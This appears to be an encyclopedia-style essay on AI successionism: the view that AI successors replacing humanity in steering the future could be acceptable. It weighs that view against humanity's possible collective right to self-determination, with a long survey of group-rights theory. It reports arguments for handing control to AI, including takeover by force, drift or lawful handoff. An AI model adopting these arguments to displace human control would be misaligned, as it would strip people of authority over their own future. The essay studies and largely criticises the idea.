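# Humanity's Collective Right to Self-Determination and Replacement by AI Successors

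## AI succession and the idea of a right against it

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by an AI system, or a population of them, in steering the future, in existing, or in both. Such an AI successor could take humanity's place by force, by drift or because people chose it. Successionism is the view that this would be acceptable or desirable if the successors were good enough. Critics can object that succession would harm individual people. A less familiar objection is that humanity as a group has a right to direct its own future, much as a people has a right to govern itself, and that succession would infringe this right even if the successors treated every living person well. This right is one of self-determination, a group's authority to decide its own political condition and future without rule by outsiders.

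A dispute between AI companies brought the subject into the news in November 2026. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

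Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the description the same day. According to Castro, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), replied that the denial fits badly with Amodei's earlier writing and with more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Amodei's argument draws a comparison with autocracy, in which even faster and better decisions by a central authority would not justify giving up self-government. The comparison applies a principle about peoples to humanity, and it needs an explanation of why the principle still holds there.

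### What successionists propose

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj and hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity, supplies one of the movement's slogans, the "worthy successor". Sutner and Ajao, who interviewed Faggella for a TechTarget podcast, quote Faggella's written definition: an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. The word "subsequently" makes moral value follow from capability, but a being is not obviously more valuable because it is more capable. In the interview, Faggella predicted that humanity would "fade out" soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks in general. Faggella thought people would have little control over this, though they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Even if this prediction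 is correct, it does not settle any question about rights, just as a small country that is certain to lose a war does not lose its claim to independence. In *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, Faggella writes openly about entitlement, presenting the podcast series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium for sympathisers at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the day in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further, and produce bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, people should let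 it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella answered that most people in the room disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed merging humans with AI, a transition that only a select group would come through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, because AIs trained on human text would in some sense continue the human spirit. Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe. One gathering of invited guests is weak evidence for that, although staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did attend.

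Eminent people have also expressed parts of this view. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting a future run by digital minds. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, compares AIs to children, whose parents should not expect to switch them off. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton was asked about AIs wiping out humanity and replied that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* describes the cosmologist Martin Rees as regarding humanity as a stepping stone from Darwinian life to a new form of intelligence.

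In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit collects many such statements and explains their appeal psychologically. On this account, people who build AI know the dangers but want to think well of themselves, and believing that replacement is noble or inevitable eases that conflict. This may be true of some of them, but it cannot show that successionism is mistaken, and for most of the essay Kulveit sets aside the question of whether it is.

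*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) objects that the label "AI successionism" hides a larger group who reject replacement by AI but want transformed human beings, merged with machines or uploaded to computers, to replace the biological species. Whether such posthumans would still belong to humanity is a hard question, distinct from whether separate AI systems may take humanity's place.

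### Loss of control and loss of existence

The writer Rudolf Laine, a critic of successionism, divides it into two kinds. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Laine finds a mild form of it reasonable, since AI might allow institutions that could not be built from fallible and corruptible officials. Laine objects to a stronger form, which holds that humans should not choose or judge at all, whether about the future of the world or about their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, in which only AIs experienced anything, could be good, and perhaps better than a human future.

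These views correspond to two possible losses from succession. In loss of control, humans survive but no longer decide the course of the future. In loss of existence, humans go extinct. The correspondence is imperfect, because somebody could believe that a world of AI minds would be good without wanting anyone to eliminate humanity to make room for it. Extinction also ends human control, whereas people might live in comfort for thousands of years after losing control.

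Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), found a similar division among technologists in San Francisco. Few welcomed extinction, but far more accepted what Teslo calls "handoverism", in which humans are well looked after in a civilisation they no longer direct. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. If that is roughly right, loss of control is the more pressing case, because it has serious defenders among people who want humanity to live.

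One of the fullest defences of AI succession is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) by Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research group Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Adelstein argues that AIs could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed of decision, and that most high-stakes decisions should therefore pass to them. Before that happens, Adelstein wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should also have stable preferences, remain open to moral argument and have done well at smaller things, such as running a company. Under this proposal, no one would need to seize power, because governments could grant digital minds economic and political rights, and these minds might become so numerous that they lawfully made nearly every decision.

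Humans can hand tasks to machines without losing control. In the reply that Castro reports, Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that designs a cancer drug from start to finish. Adelstein compares handoff with representative democracy, in which voters also give power away. But voters can dismiss their representatives, so the comparison holds only for a handoff that humans could reverse. Adelstein and Forethought discuss reversibility as an open question. Humans may also lose control without handing it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science.

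Adelstein also compares AI succession to the young taking over from the old in every generation without any formal transfer. *Why I am not a successionist* in effect answers this comparison. It contrasts humans' evolution from chimp-like ancestors with a scenario in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas grew clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. The example suggests that those who are replaced can have grounds for complaint even when the transition is gentle and their successors are better, though it does not prove that the llamas did wrong.

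### What it is to hold a right

Someone may think succession very bad without thinking that humanity has a right against it. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve them from extinction. They consider a successor only if a severe threat, such as climate change or an incurable virus, has brought humanity to the brink. Their claim about humanity's value does not by itself establish a right against succession. Old paintings are also valuable, and people ought to look after them, but a painting has no right that a vandal violates by slashing it.

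A claim-right is a right that puts someone else under a duty owed to the right-holder. Suppose the households in an apartment building own the garden behind it. The neighbours owe the households a duty to keep out, and the households can complain if the neighbours ignore it. To infringe the right is to act against this duty, as a neighbour would by dumping rubble in the garden. If the households had agreed to the rubble beforehand, they would have waived the right, and the neighbour would not have infringed it.

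Suppose a fire breaks out next door, and the fire brigade drives an engine across the flower beds. Nobody waived the right, so the firefighters infringe it, but they act permissibly because the emergency overrides it. The households can still expect an explanation, and probably new flower beds. Now suppose a property developer would turn the plot into a far finer garden and open it to a thousand visitors a day. Most people would deny that this alone entitles the developer to take it. Much of the disagreement with successionists is about whether superior AI successors are more like the fire engine or the developer.

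If humanity has such a right, the duty to respect it falls first on those who could bring succession about: AI developers, the governments that license or fund them, and anyone else who could approve a handover. AI successors would also owe this duty if they can have duties at all. Most of these duty-bearers would belong to the group they owe the duty to, but people can owe duties to a group they belong to. If one of twelve householders who shared a garden secretly sold it, that householder would wrong the other eleven.

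Each household also owns its own flat. A burglar who breaks into all twelve flats infringes twelve rights, and each household can waive only its own. The garden is the object of a single right. No household can waive it alone, and a trespasser there wrongs the households together without having set foot in anybody's home. "Humans have a right not to be replaced" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that each of some eight billion people has a right, for instance a right not to be killed. Or it may mean that humanity has a group right, one that a group holds as a group and not through its members one by one. (Theories of group rights differ over whether the holder is a single entity or the members jointly.)

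The two readings diverge when succession harms nobody in particular. Digital minds might gain the vote, outnumber humans and decide every major question, while all humans keep their homes, incomes and votes. No single person had a right to decide the future of the world, so it is hard to say whose individual right anyone has infringed. Or everyone now alive might freely prefer the company of AIs to raising children, and the species would end without anyone being killed. If either case involves a wrong, it is hard to identify without considering humanity as a group.

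A group right can also protect a person less than an individual right would. If humanity could waive its right by majority vote, the outvoted minority would have no complaint under that right, though they would keep their individual rights to life.

### The argument in six premises

Unlike the households, who have a deed to their garden, humanity has no document that establishes its right, so the right has to be argued for. The argument below is a reconstruction from separate bodies of work on group rights, self-determination, human extinction and AI succession, and no one author makes it in full.

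1. Groups can hold rights.
2. Humanity is a group of the kind that can hold them.
3. The reasons for which peoples have a right to self-determination hold for humanity too.
4. Succession would infringe this right, in ways that individual rights do not cover.
5. Neither the successors' own claims nor their greater value defeats the right.
6. Nobody has validly waived it.

If all six premises are true, whoever brings about succession wrongs humanity. Someone who believes that only individuals have rights will reject the first premise, and must then explain some other way what is wrong with a comfortable handover, or accept that nothing is. Someone else may accept that humanity has the right but think it adds nothing, because individual rights already forbid every kind of succession worth forbidding. It is also possible to accept the right but think the successors' value is great enough to override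 it. Someone who holds this view would need to explain what humans should receive in return, just as the fire brigade owes the households compensation for their flower beds.

The self-determination argument applies better to loss of control than to extinction. A right to govern oneself plainly protects against being governed by others. It protects against extinction only because a group that no longer exists cannot govern itself, and this reason is much weaker if the group chose to end its own existence.

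Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives three replies to the worry that handoff would disenfranchise humans. The first is that avoiding handoff would probably disenfranchise far more beings, namely digital minds, and more seriously, which gives them a claim that competes with humanity's. The second is a compromise in which humans keep the resources near them and AIs decide about distant regions of space. This would make the infringement smaller without removing it. The third is the most fundamental. Adelstein says that on a number of plausible views, the quality of a system's decisions makes it desirable, whether or not those affected had a say. If so, the usual case for the self-determination of peoples is also weakened, and colonial rule would have been acceptable wherever it was competent enough. Few successionists would want to defend that, though they could answer that no empire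 was ever as wise as the AIs they have in mind. The philosopher Derek Shiller challenges the same part of the case by appealing to the value of the resulting lives, arguing for replacement on the grounds that artificial beings might have much better lives than humans.

The premise that humanity has not waived this right looks the safest, since humanity has never voted on succession or been in a position to. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity enters the handover plans. Kulveit says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would come mainly through force or trickery, neither of which produces a valid waiver. But Kulveit also says that people now alive have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans. On that principle, even a unanimous vote to let humanity end would not be a valid waiver, now or in any later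 century, as long as more people could still be born. Kulveit does allow that a wiser humanity might choose "some handover" after reflection. Consent to losing control may therefore need different rules from consent to extinction, because humans who had handed over control would still be alive to regret it.

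## How a group can hold a right

The first premise of the argument is that groups can hold rights. The law routinely gives groups rights. Companies can sue their debtors, churches can own land, and universities can sign contracts. But the law can also withhold rights. People under colonial rule who claim a right to govern themselves know that colonial law doesn't give them one. They are claiming a moral right, and whether groups can hold moral rights is much more disputed among philosophers than whether they can hold legal ones.

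### What counts as a group right

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Group Rights*, Peter Jones distinguishes group rights from rights that people have because they are members of a group. A student has a right to use the university library only because she belongs to the university, but the right is hers, so a librarian who turns her away wrongs her, not the university. A citizen's right to vote is also individual. A people's right to self-determination, the standard example of a group right, belongs to the people as a whole.

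Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher who defends minority rights, introduced a further term, the group-differentiated right, for a right that a society gives to one group within it and not to everyone. Suppose a state lets only members of an indigenous minority fish in a certain river. If each member may fish, and may complain on their own when a warden interferes, the right is group-differentiated but individual. If the state also lets the minority govern itself, that right is group-differentiated too, but it is a group right because no member could exercise it alone.

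An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why a people's right to self-determination can't be built out of its members' rights to run their own lives. My right to run my life gives me no say over yours, whereas a people that governs itself makes laws for everyone in it. Combining many individuals' rights over their own lives therefore never produces a right to make laws for all of them. The value of individual freedom may still be part of the reason why a people should govern itself.

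### The will theory and the interest theory

Philosophers also disagree about what makes anyone a right holder, and the answer largely determines which groups can hold rights. According to the will theory, also called the choice theory, the holder is whoever controls another's duty. Someone who lends a friend fifty pounds has a right to repayment because they can demand the money or forgive the debt. On this theory, only beings capable of choice can have rights.

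According to the interest theory, the holder of a right is whoever has the interest that justifies the duty. Raz (1988) gives the best-known version in *The Nature of Rights*. Someone has a right if they are capable of having rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for putting somebody else under a duty.

The theories differ about who holds a right when one person benefits from a duty and another controls it. Suppose a childminder promises a mother to look after her baby on Friday. Only the mother can release the childminder from the promise, so a will theorist would say that she alone holds a right. An interest theorist can say that the baby also has a right to care, because its need is reason enough to place the childminder under a duty.

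On Raz's account, a right-holder must be either a being whose well-being has ultimate value or an "artificial person" such as a corporation. Benefiting from a duty is not enough. Someone who has promised to water a neighbour's plants has a duty that benefits the plants, but the plants have no right to the water, because their flourishing has no ultimate value and matters only for what it contributes to something else.

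### Groups that can act

If a right-holder must be able to choose, a group can hold a right only if it has a way of choosing. Peter French, in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), distinguishes aggregates, such as the people at a bus stop or all middle-income earners, from conglomerates, such as the Red Cross or the US Congress. Corlett (1994), in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*, lists three features that French finds only in conglomerates: procedures for choosing a course of action, standards for members that are usually stricter than those for the general public, and defined roles that give some members power over others. Because new people can fill these roles, the Red Cross remains the same organisation when its staff change, whereas the people at a bus stop become a different aggregate when one of them leaves.

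Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more general account in *Group Agency* (2011). *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) restates it: an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent goals, and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. Even a thermostat meets these conditions, so they cannot be enough for having rights. List and Pettit add that, to have rights, an agent must be able to take part in a system of obligations, as a company does when it signs contracts, keeps them and enforces them against others.

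List uses a case about three judges to answer the worry that a group's beliefs are only its members' beliefs. The judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that the contract was valid, that it prohibited a certain act, and that he did that act. The first judge doubts only that the contract was valid, the second only that it prohibited the act, and the third only that the defendant did it. Each judge therefore thinks the defendant is not liable. But on each question, two of the three judges answer yes. If the court votes on the questions separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it finds him liable. This verdict depends entirely on the judges' votes, but none of them believes it, so it is natural to attribute it to the court.

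The example supports the claim that groups can be agents, but List thinks that agency gives them only derivative rights, which exist because they are useful to somebody else. On this view, a being matters morally in itself only if it has conscious experience or at least the potential for it. A company has no conscious experience, so its right to own its offices, for example, is justified only to the extent that it serves people.

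Adina Preda, who works with the will theory, restricts group rights to groups with a collective decision procedure. On her view, an ethnic or linguistic group without one has no rights as a group, although its members may have individual rights connected with their language or customs. This would count against humanity today, which has no procedure for deciding anything as a whole. But a collection of people of any kind could meet the requirement by setting up a suitable procedure.

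### Groups that have interests

The interest theory allows more groups to hold rights, because a group may be better or worse off without being able to decide anything. Dwight Newman, in *Community and Collective Rights* (2011), distinguishes a set, which becomes a different set whenever its membership changes, from a collectivity, which can remain the same as members come and go. A collectivity has central values and a structure that distinguishes members from outsiders. Newman counts hockey teams and cultural groups as collectivities, as well as corporations and churches. A collectivity has an interest in whatever makes its life as a collectivity go better, and its interests generate a right when they are important enough to justify a duty.

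Corlett defends this wider view by pointing out that most people think infants have rights, even though infants cannot make the choices that the will theory requires. By the same reasoning, a group should not be automatically disqualified because it has no body to make decisions for it. This is a good objection to requiring that every right-holder be able to choose. It gives weaker support to the claim that unorganised groups can hold rights, because a baby has experiences and a well-being of its own, while a linguistic minority has neither apart from the people who speak the language. An interest theorist therefore has to explain whether the interest behind a group right belongs to the group or to its members.

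### "Its" right or "their" right

Twelve households that share a garden could own it in two ways. They could set up a residents' company and transfer the deed to it. The company would own the garden even after all twelve households had moved out, and its interests could conflict with theirs. Or the households could own the garden jointly, without creating a separate owner.

Jones draws a similar distinction between two conceptions of group rights. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and only their moral standing is involved. It is still a group right because no member holds it separately. A residents' company gets its standing from the law, but defenders of corporate moral rights have to explain where a group gets its moral standing.

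Raz gave the collective conception its most influential form. On his account, a collective right must meet three conditions. First, the interests of human beings must justify putting someone under a duty, so the argument never appeals to a group's interest beyond theirs. Second, people must have these interests as members of the group, in a public good, and the right must be a right to this good because it serves them as members. A public good is available to everyone in the group, and one person's use of it leaves no less for the others. Third, no single member's interest in the good can be enough to justify the duty, because otherwise that member could claim the good alone.

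Jones gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians and a network of walkways would make them safer. The pedestrians have an ordinary human interest in not being run over, and the walkways would be open to all of them. One pedestrian's safety would not oblige the city to build the whole network, but the safety of all its pedestrians might. If it did, the pedestrians would have a collective right to have the city build and maintain the walkways.

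Jones uses the pedestrians to show how little a group needs in order to have a right, and does not insist that real pedestrians have this one. A person could value a safe walkway even if nobody else used it, so a group can have a right to something that people could also enjoy alone. The pedestrians also don't need a committee, a common ancestry or any feeling of belonging. Jones sees no reason why a shared interest should not be enough to make people a group, although Raz's second condition suggests that they must already be one before they can have the relevant interest.

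On this account, the size of a group affects the strength of its claim. Public services in a minority language cost money, for example, and two million speakers have a stronger claim to them than forty. Some theorists find this disturbing because people often appeal to rights to stop a majority's many small interests from outweighing an individual, while on this account many small interests can together ground a right.

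The collective conception also has trouble with changing membership. Newman observes that if the holders are simply the present members, there is a new holder whenever anyone joins or leaves. Jones thinks this is tolerable as long as the interests of the old and new members are reasonably continuous. His answer works for the pedestrians, but it fits less well with how people speak of a nation's historic claim to its land, which they attribute to one nation that has lasted for centuries. Members also have some interests only because their group has them. A football club that aims to win has an interest in dropping a slow striker, and the striker shares that interest only as a member of the club. Explaining a right based on such an interest requires the corporate conception.

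### Goods that nobody can enjoy alone

Denise Réaume, a legal philosopher, tried to identify group rights by the kind of good they are rights to. Clean air is a public good, but I would benefit from it just as much if nobody else did. I can enjoy the conviviality of a party, however, only if others enjoy it with me. Réaume calls goods of this kind participatory. They include friendship, team games and at least some aspects of a shared language or culture. Réaume argues that because no individual can enjoy such a good alone, no individual can have a right to it, so any right to it must belong to a group. For example, the players in an orchestra together hold the right that it play as an orchestra, though each violinist may have an individual right to take part.

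Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. I cannot enjoy speaking my native language unless others speak it with me, but this does not show that nobody could owe it to me to do so. Whether they owe me this depends on how much I need it and how much it would burden them. Morauta doubts that anyone has such a right in the case of language, but sees no reason to rule it out for every participatory good.

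Jones accepts the point about logic and adds a moral one. If only one citizen had a right that the nation be self-determining, the others would live in a self-governing country because that person was entitled to it, and that person would have a right over their lives that they themselves lacked. This is logically possible but unacceptable among people of equal standing. Réaume's conclusion therefore looks right for self-determination, though the reason is the equality of the members rather than the structure of the good.

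### Three sceptical arguments

Narveson (1991), in *Collective Rights?*, is inclined to deny that collective rights exist. On this view, a group is nothing beyond its individual members, and only individuals literally decide, value or reason. If a newspaper reports that a crowd was angry, it means that people in the crowd were angry. By the same reasoning, "the nation has a right" should mean that people in the nation have rights, and anyone who thinks the nation is a further right-holder has taken a convenient phrase too literally.

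The court that reaches a verdict none of its judges believes is some evidence against this, since "the court found him liable" is hard to translate into a report of what the judges thought. Waldron (2002) adds in *Taking Group Rights Carefully* that logic alone cannot exclude group rights, and that the idea of a collective decision is familiar. A more direct reply is that Narveson's argument applies to the corporate conception. Nobody who says that pedestrians jointly have a right to walkways believes in a further being called the Pedestrians. Narveson allows for this reply, writing that individualism does not exclude group rights in every reasonable sense of the term.

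Michael Hartney argues that even if groups are real, they have no moral rights, because only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. Many defenders of group rights accept this premise but deny that the conclusion follows. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, argues that some group rights cannot be reduced to individual rights, although individuals' interests ultimately justify them. Newman, List and Pettit also accept group rights while holding that individuals are what ultimately matters. Hartney's premise therefore limits the purposes that group rights can serve, but does not rule them out.

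In *On Human Rights* (2008), James Griffin examines supposed group rights case by case and argues that they either are not rights or reduce to the rights of individuals. A town's supposed right to clean air, for example, may reduce in this way. A factory that fills the town with fumes wrongs each resident who has to breathe them, and the town seems to have no complaint beyond those of its residents.

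Other group rights are harder to reduce to individual rights. When a people votes on independence, each citizen has a right to cast a vote. But the vote has one result for everybody, and no voter holds on their own the right to have that result settle the matter. Jones argues on these grounds that an act of collective self-determination cannot be understood as many individual acts of self-determination performed at once. Griffin's case-by-case method may eliminate many group rights, but it cannot rule out those that survive inspection.

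Preda's *Group rights and shared interests* (2013) raises the objection that bears most directly on Raz and Jones. She challenges attempts to derive a group right from individual interests without giving the group any standing of its own. One cyclist's interest in a cycle path is too weak to oblige a city to build it, so the fact that many cyclists share the interest has to add the missing weight. Preda questions whether sharing can turn a weak interest into a weightier one. A shared interest is like a single note played by a whole orchestra, which is louder but still not music. If combining the interests did create a new one, it would belong to the group itself, and the conception would have become corporate.

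Alternatively, each interest stays as weak as it was, and the number of interests justifies the duty. Preda accepts that numbers can do this, but raises two difficulties. First, interest theorists hold that rights ground duties, whereas here one must establish the duty before there is any right. Second, the people whose interests justify a right are not always the people who hold it. For example, the public's interest in news helps to justify a journalist's right to protect sources. The interests of many cyclists might likewise justify a duty that corresponds to many individual rights, such as each cyclist's right to a fair share of public resources. Preda concludes that interests can support a genuine group right only if the group has an irreducible interest of its own.

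The difficulty about the order of rights and duties applies to individuals as well as groups. On Raz's definition, a person has a right only if their interest is sufficient to put someone else under a duty, and Preda acknowledges that the criticism is general. The argument about who holds the right is stronger, and it may well be correct for cycle paths, because each cyclist can use the path separately and claim a share of its cost. It is weaker for goods that nobody can divide into shares, such as the authority to settle a country's constitution.

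Preda also argues that a jointly held right would be absurdly fragile. She compares joint holders to people lifting heavy furniture, each of whom is necessary, and infers that the right would vanish if one cyclist moved away. But Raz requires only that no single member's interest be sufficient, not that every member's interest be necessary. If ten people are carrying a piano that eight could manage, two can leave without the rest dropping it. Preda also notes that her argument may not refute versions of the collective conception that don't rely on the interest theory. Her case shows that defenders of that conception need to choose their examples carefully, and that a shared interest in something divisible is a poor model for self-determination.

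### Rights over members and rights against outsiders

Someone may accept that groups can hold rights and still fear that groups would use them against their own members. The leaders of a religious minority might invoke its right to preserve its way of life against a woman who wants to marry an outsider. People do not choose their ethnic group and cannot leave it as easily as they could resign from a tennis club. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics allege that giving rights to traditional communities often strengthens conservative elites at the expense of women and dissenters. The corporate conception adds to the worry because it treats the group as having moral standing of its own, so the group's interests could outweigh those of its members.

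One reply is to recognise only rights held against outsiders. Kymlicka is reluctant to let groups use their rights to restrict their own members, and Réaume limits rights to participatory goods in much the same way. Preda gives the example of Irish, which many people in Ireland speak reasonably well and would like to preserve, though most of them use English from day to day. A right against these people would allow the group to make them speak Irish, whereas a right against outsiders would require only that others not obstruct the language, and perhaps that they help pay for schools that teach in it.

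On the collective conception, a group seems unable to hold a right against its own members. The members would hold the right jointly, so each would hold it partly against himself or herself, which most philosophers think is impossible. Preda points out that a self-governing group makes rules for its members, so it needs powers over them as well as a claim that outsiders leave it alone. She infers that any right to self-determination must be corporate.

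This inference is open to question. If ten of the twelve households vote to ban bonfires in the garden, the two that lost the vote owe it to the others to comply, and no household needs a right against itself. Jones says that describing a group's right to make decisions that bind its members individually is just describing democracy. A group can also have a claim against outsiders when its authority over its members is narrow. An empire wrongs a people by invading it, even if the people's own government has no right to tell anyone whom to marry.

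Individual rights can limit that authority. Many people already understand self-determination as a people's right to govern itself within the bounds of its members' human rights. Newman also proposes that a group's demands on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests. List and Pettit would give groups fewer rights than individuals because groups are usually so much more powerful. These limits do not guarantee that a group will treat its members well, and a right that keeps outsiders from interfering may leave a dissident alone with the people she most needs protection from. But anyone who would deny a minority self-government for that reason assumes that the surrounding state would treat its members better, and some theorists doubt that it generally would.

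## Whether humanity can be a right-holder

"Humanity" can mean a biological species, all the people now alive, or a community that spans generations and includes the dead and the unborn. These can have different fates. If everyone alive chose to have no more children, they could all live to old age while the species died out. Or suppose that, long after the last human death, AIs thawed frozen human embryos and raised children who never learned a human language or heard of anyone who had lived before them. The species would have survived, but the community would arguably have ended. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century, even if the species and the community both flourish.

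Someone who argues that the species must survive, and concludes that the people of today should decide its future, has switched from one meaning of "humanity" to another. Each kind of "humanity" needs its own argument that it can hold a right.

### The species

The best-known argument that a species has no rights comes from Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. It relies on his interest principle, that only beings that have or can have interests can hold rights. One reason for the principle is that somebody must be able to represent a right-holder, and nobody can represent a thing that has no interests. The other is that a right-holder must be able to benefit. The Taj Mahal would decay without care, and its custodians may have a duty to maintain it, but they do so for the people who value it, because the building itself cannot benefit.

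Feinberg thinks interests arise from desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. An individual elephant has these, but the elephant species doesn't want or believe anything. People have duties to protect endangered species, but on Feinberg's view they owe these duties to future human beings. By the same reasoning, *Homo sapiens* has no interests, although every human being does. A state or a church is different because its rules define offices, and the officeholders can make claims in its name. But Feinberg thinks its interests are ultimately those of its members.

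Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, argues that the human species has interests of its own. A species, on this account, is an individual thing located in space and time. It can't be a class, like the class of red objects, because species evolve, split and go extinct, and classes don't. Johnson also thinks a species is alive because it is, as much as any organism, an ongoing process that takes in energy and uses feedback to keep itself within a range of favourable states. In Johnson's view, any living entity has an interest in whatever helps it function coherently and effectively.

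Johnson argues that interests don't require consciousness, because slander can wrong a person who never hears of it, and that a species' interests are not just the sum of its members' interests. Some species, for example, benefit from having predators, even though the predators harm the animals they eat. Johnson accepts that the human species' interests could also conflict with those of individual people, and that humanity's certain extinction would justify overriding many people's interests. This revives the fear that the interests of a group with its own moral standing could outweigh those of its members.

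Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, accept that a species is an individual thing, but point out that rocks and pretzels are too. They doubt that a species is alive in a sense that matters. An organism develops within limits that its genes set, whereas a species can evolve in indefinitely many directions and so has no fixed range of states to maintain. Loosening the definition of life to include species makes it less plausible that every living thing has interests. The slander example shows only that some of a being's unconscious interests matter when the being already matters morally, and whether a species matters at all is the point in dispute. Johnson's argument also appeals to nothing special about humans, so it would give the same standing to wolves, stinging nettles and *E. coli*.

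Sandler and Crane also ask what a species' interests would be, and conclude that a species functions well if it lasts, has a large population and adapts to change. None of these is an interest in deciding anything. AI successors could keep ten billion healthy humans on a well-run reserve and manage their breeding to preserve genetic diversity, and the species might do better than it did under human management. Johnson would probably object to the reserve. He condemns the creation of the Epsilons, the stunted workers of *Brave New World*, as a debasement of humanity even though no individual is worse off. But it is hard to explain what is wrong with the reserve without mentioning how the people in it live, and Sandler and Crane warn against confusing a species' flourishing with that of its members. Johnson's argument would therefore support at most a right against extinction, and he writes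 of moral concern for the species, not of its rights.

A species might instead have value, whether or not it has interests. In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995), Rolston describes a species as a historical lineage that passes through the organisms belonging to it. When one *Rhododendron chapmanii*, a rare shrub of the American Southeast, dies, another replaces it, but the extinction of the species ends a lineage that took millions of years to develop, along with everything it might have become. Rolston calls this "superkilling". He argues that human-caused extinction differs from natural extinction as murder differs from death by natural causes, partly because natural extinction usually makes room for other species while human-caused extinction leaves nothing in its place. A successionist could reply that AI succession leaves something in humanity's place, so this part of Rolston's case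 does not clearly apply to it.

Rolston thinks rights are a poor category for species and bases people's duties on the value of the species. But the value of a thing, such as an old painting, can be a reason to preserve it without anyone owing a duty to the thing itself. Rolston does speak of duties to species, and says that species have a welfare of their own. If they did, these duties would be hard to distinguish from duties that correspond to claim-rights. Feinberg, however, denies that species have a welfare of their own, and their value cannot establish that they do.

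### Humanity as an agent

Humanity, in any of the word's three senses, is not a group agent on List and Pettit's account, and it lacks the capacity for choice that the will theory requires. A species makes no choices, and the dead and the unborn cannot join in any decision. The people now alive could in principle decide together, but they have no common procedure for doing so. The World Health Organization and national governments organised the vaccinations against smallpox, and nobody asked humanity whether to begin, though it is natural to say that humanity eradicated the disease. Nobody could have accepted an offer on humanity's behalf or released anyone from a debt to it.

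The United Nations is plausibly a group agent, since it passes resolutions, signs treaties and employs staff, but it does not readily fill this gap because its members are states. A dictator's ambassador to the United Nations, for example, speaks for the dictator's government and may not speak for anybody else in the country. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, made the same point about the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations. In *The Concept of the Political*, he described the League as a society of states that presupposed their existence and regulated some of their relations.

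Even if every government were democratic, another difficulty would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Paul Sheehy's point that once an institution is separate from its members, its rights may belong to it rather than to the group. People do not usually call Parliament's rights group rights. If the right against succession belonged to the United Nations, humanity's protection would have begun in 1945 and would end if the member states dissolved the organisation. The United Nations could also survive succession. If AIs gradually replaced its diplomats and officials, it could still hold the right even though humans no longer decided anything.

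In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe argues that a group can have moral obligations without being an agent. Suppose people have a right to enough food, but no particular person or state has a duty to provide it. Wringe suggests that the duty may then fall on what he calls the global collective, meaning all the rational agents alive at a given time. He concedes that this collective is not an agent on the usual accounts. Some argue that only agents can have obligations, because nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. Wringe replies that this shows at most that the group must be able to become an agent. People can form a corporation without already being one, and there is no reason in principle why the world's population could not organise itself too.

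A second objection is that an obligation needs somebody who can take notice of it. Wringe accepts this, but denies that the person who takes notice must be the one who has the obligation. If small children ought to be quiet at the theatre, their parents are the people to tell. One might also think that the German people in 1945 had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally responsible for their crimes. No individual German could do this alone, and the country had no collective agent to do it for them. But individual Germans could help to build a state with a just legal system, and Wringe thinks the collective duty gave them reason to do so.

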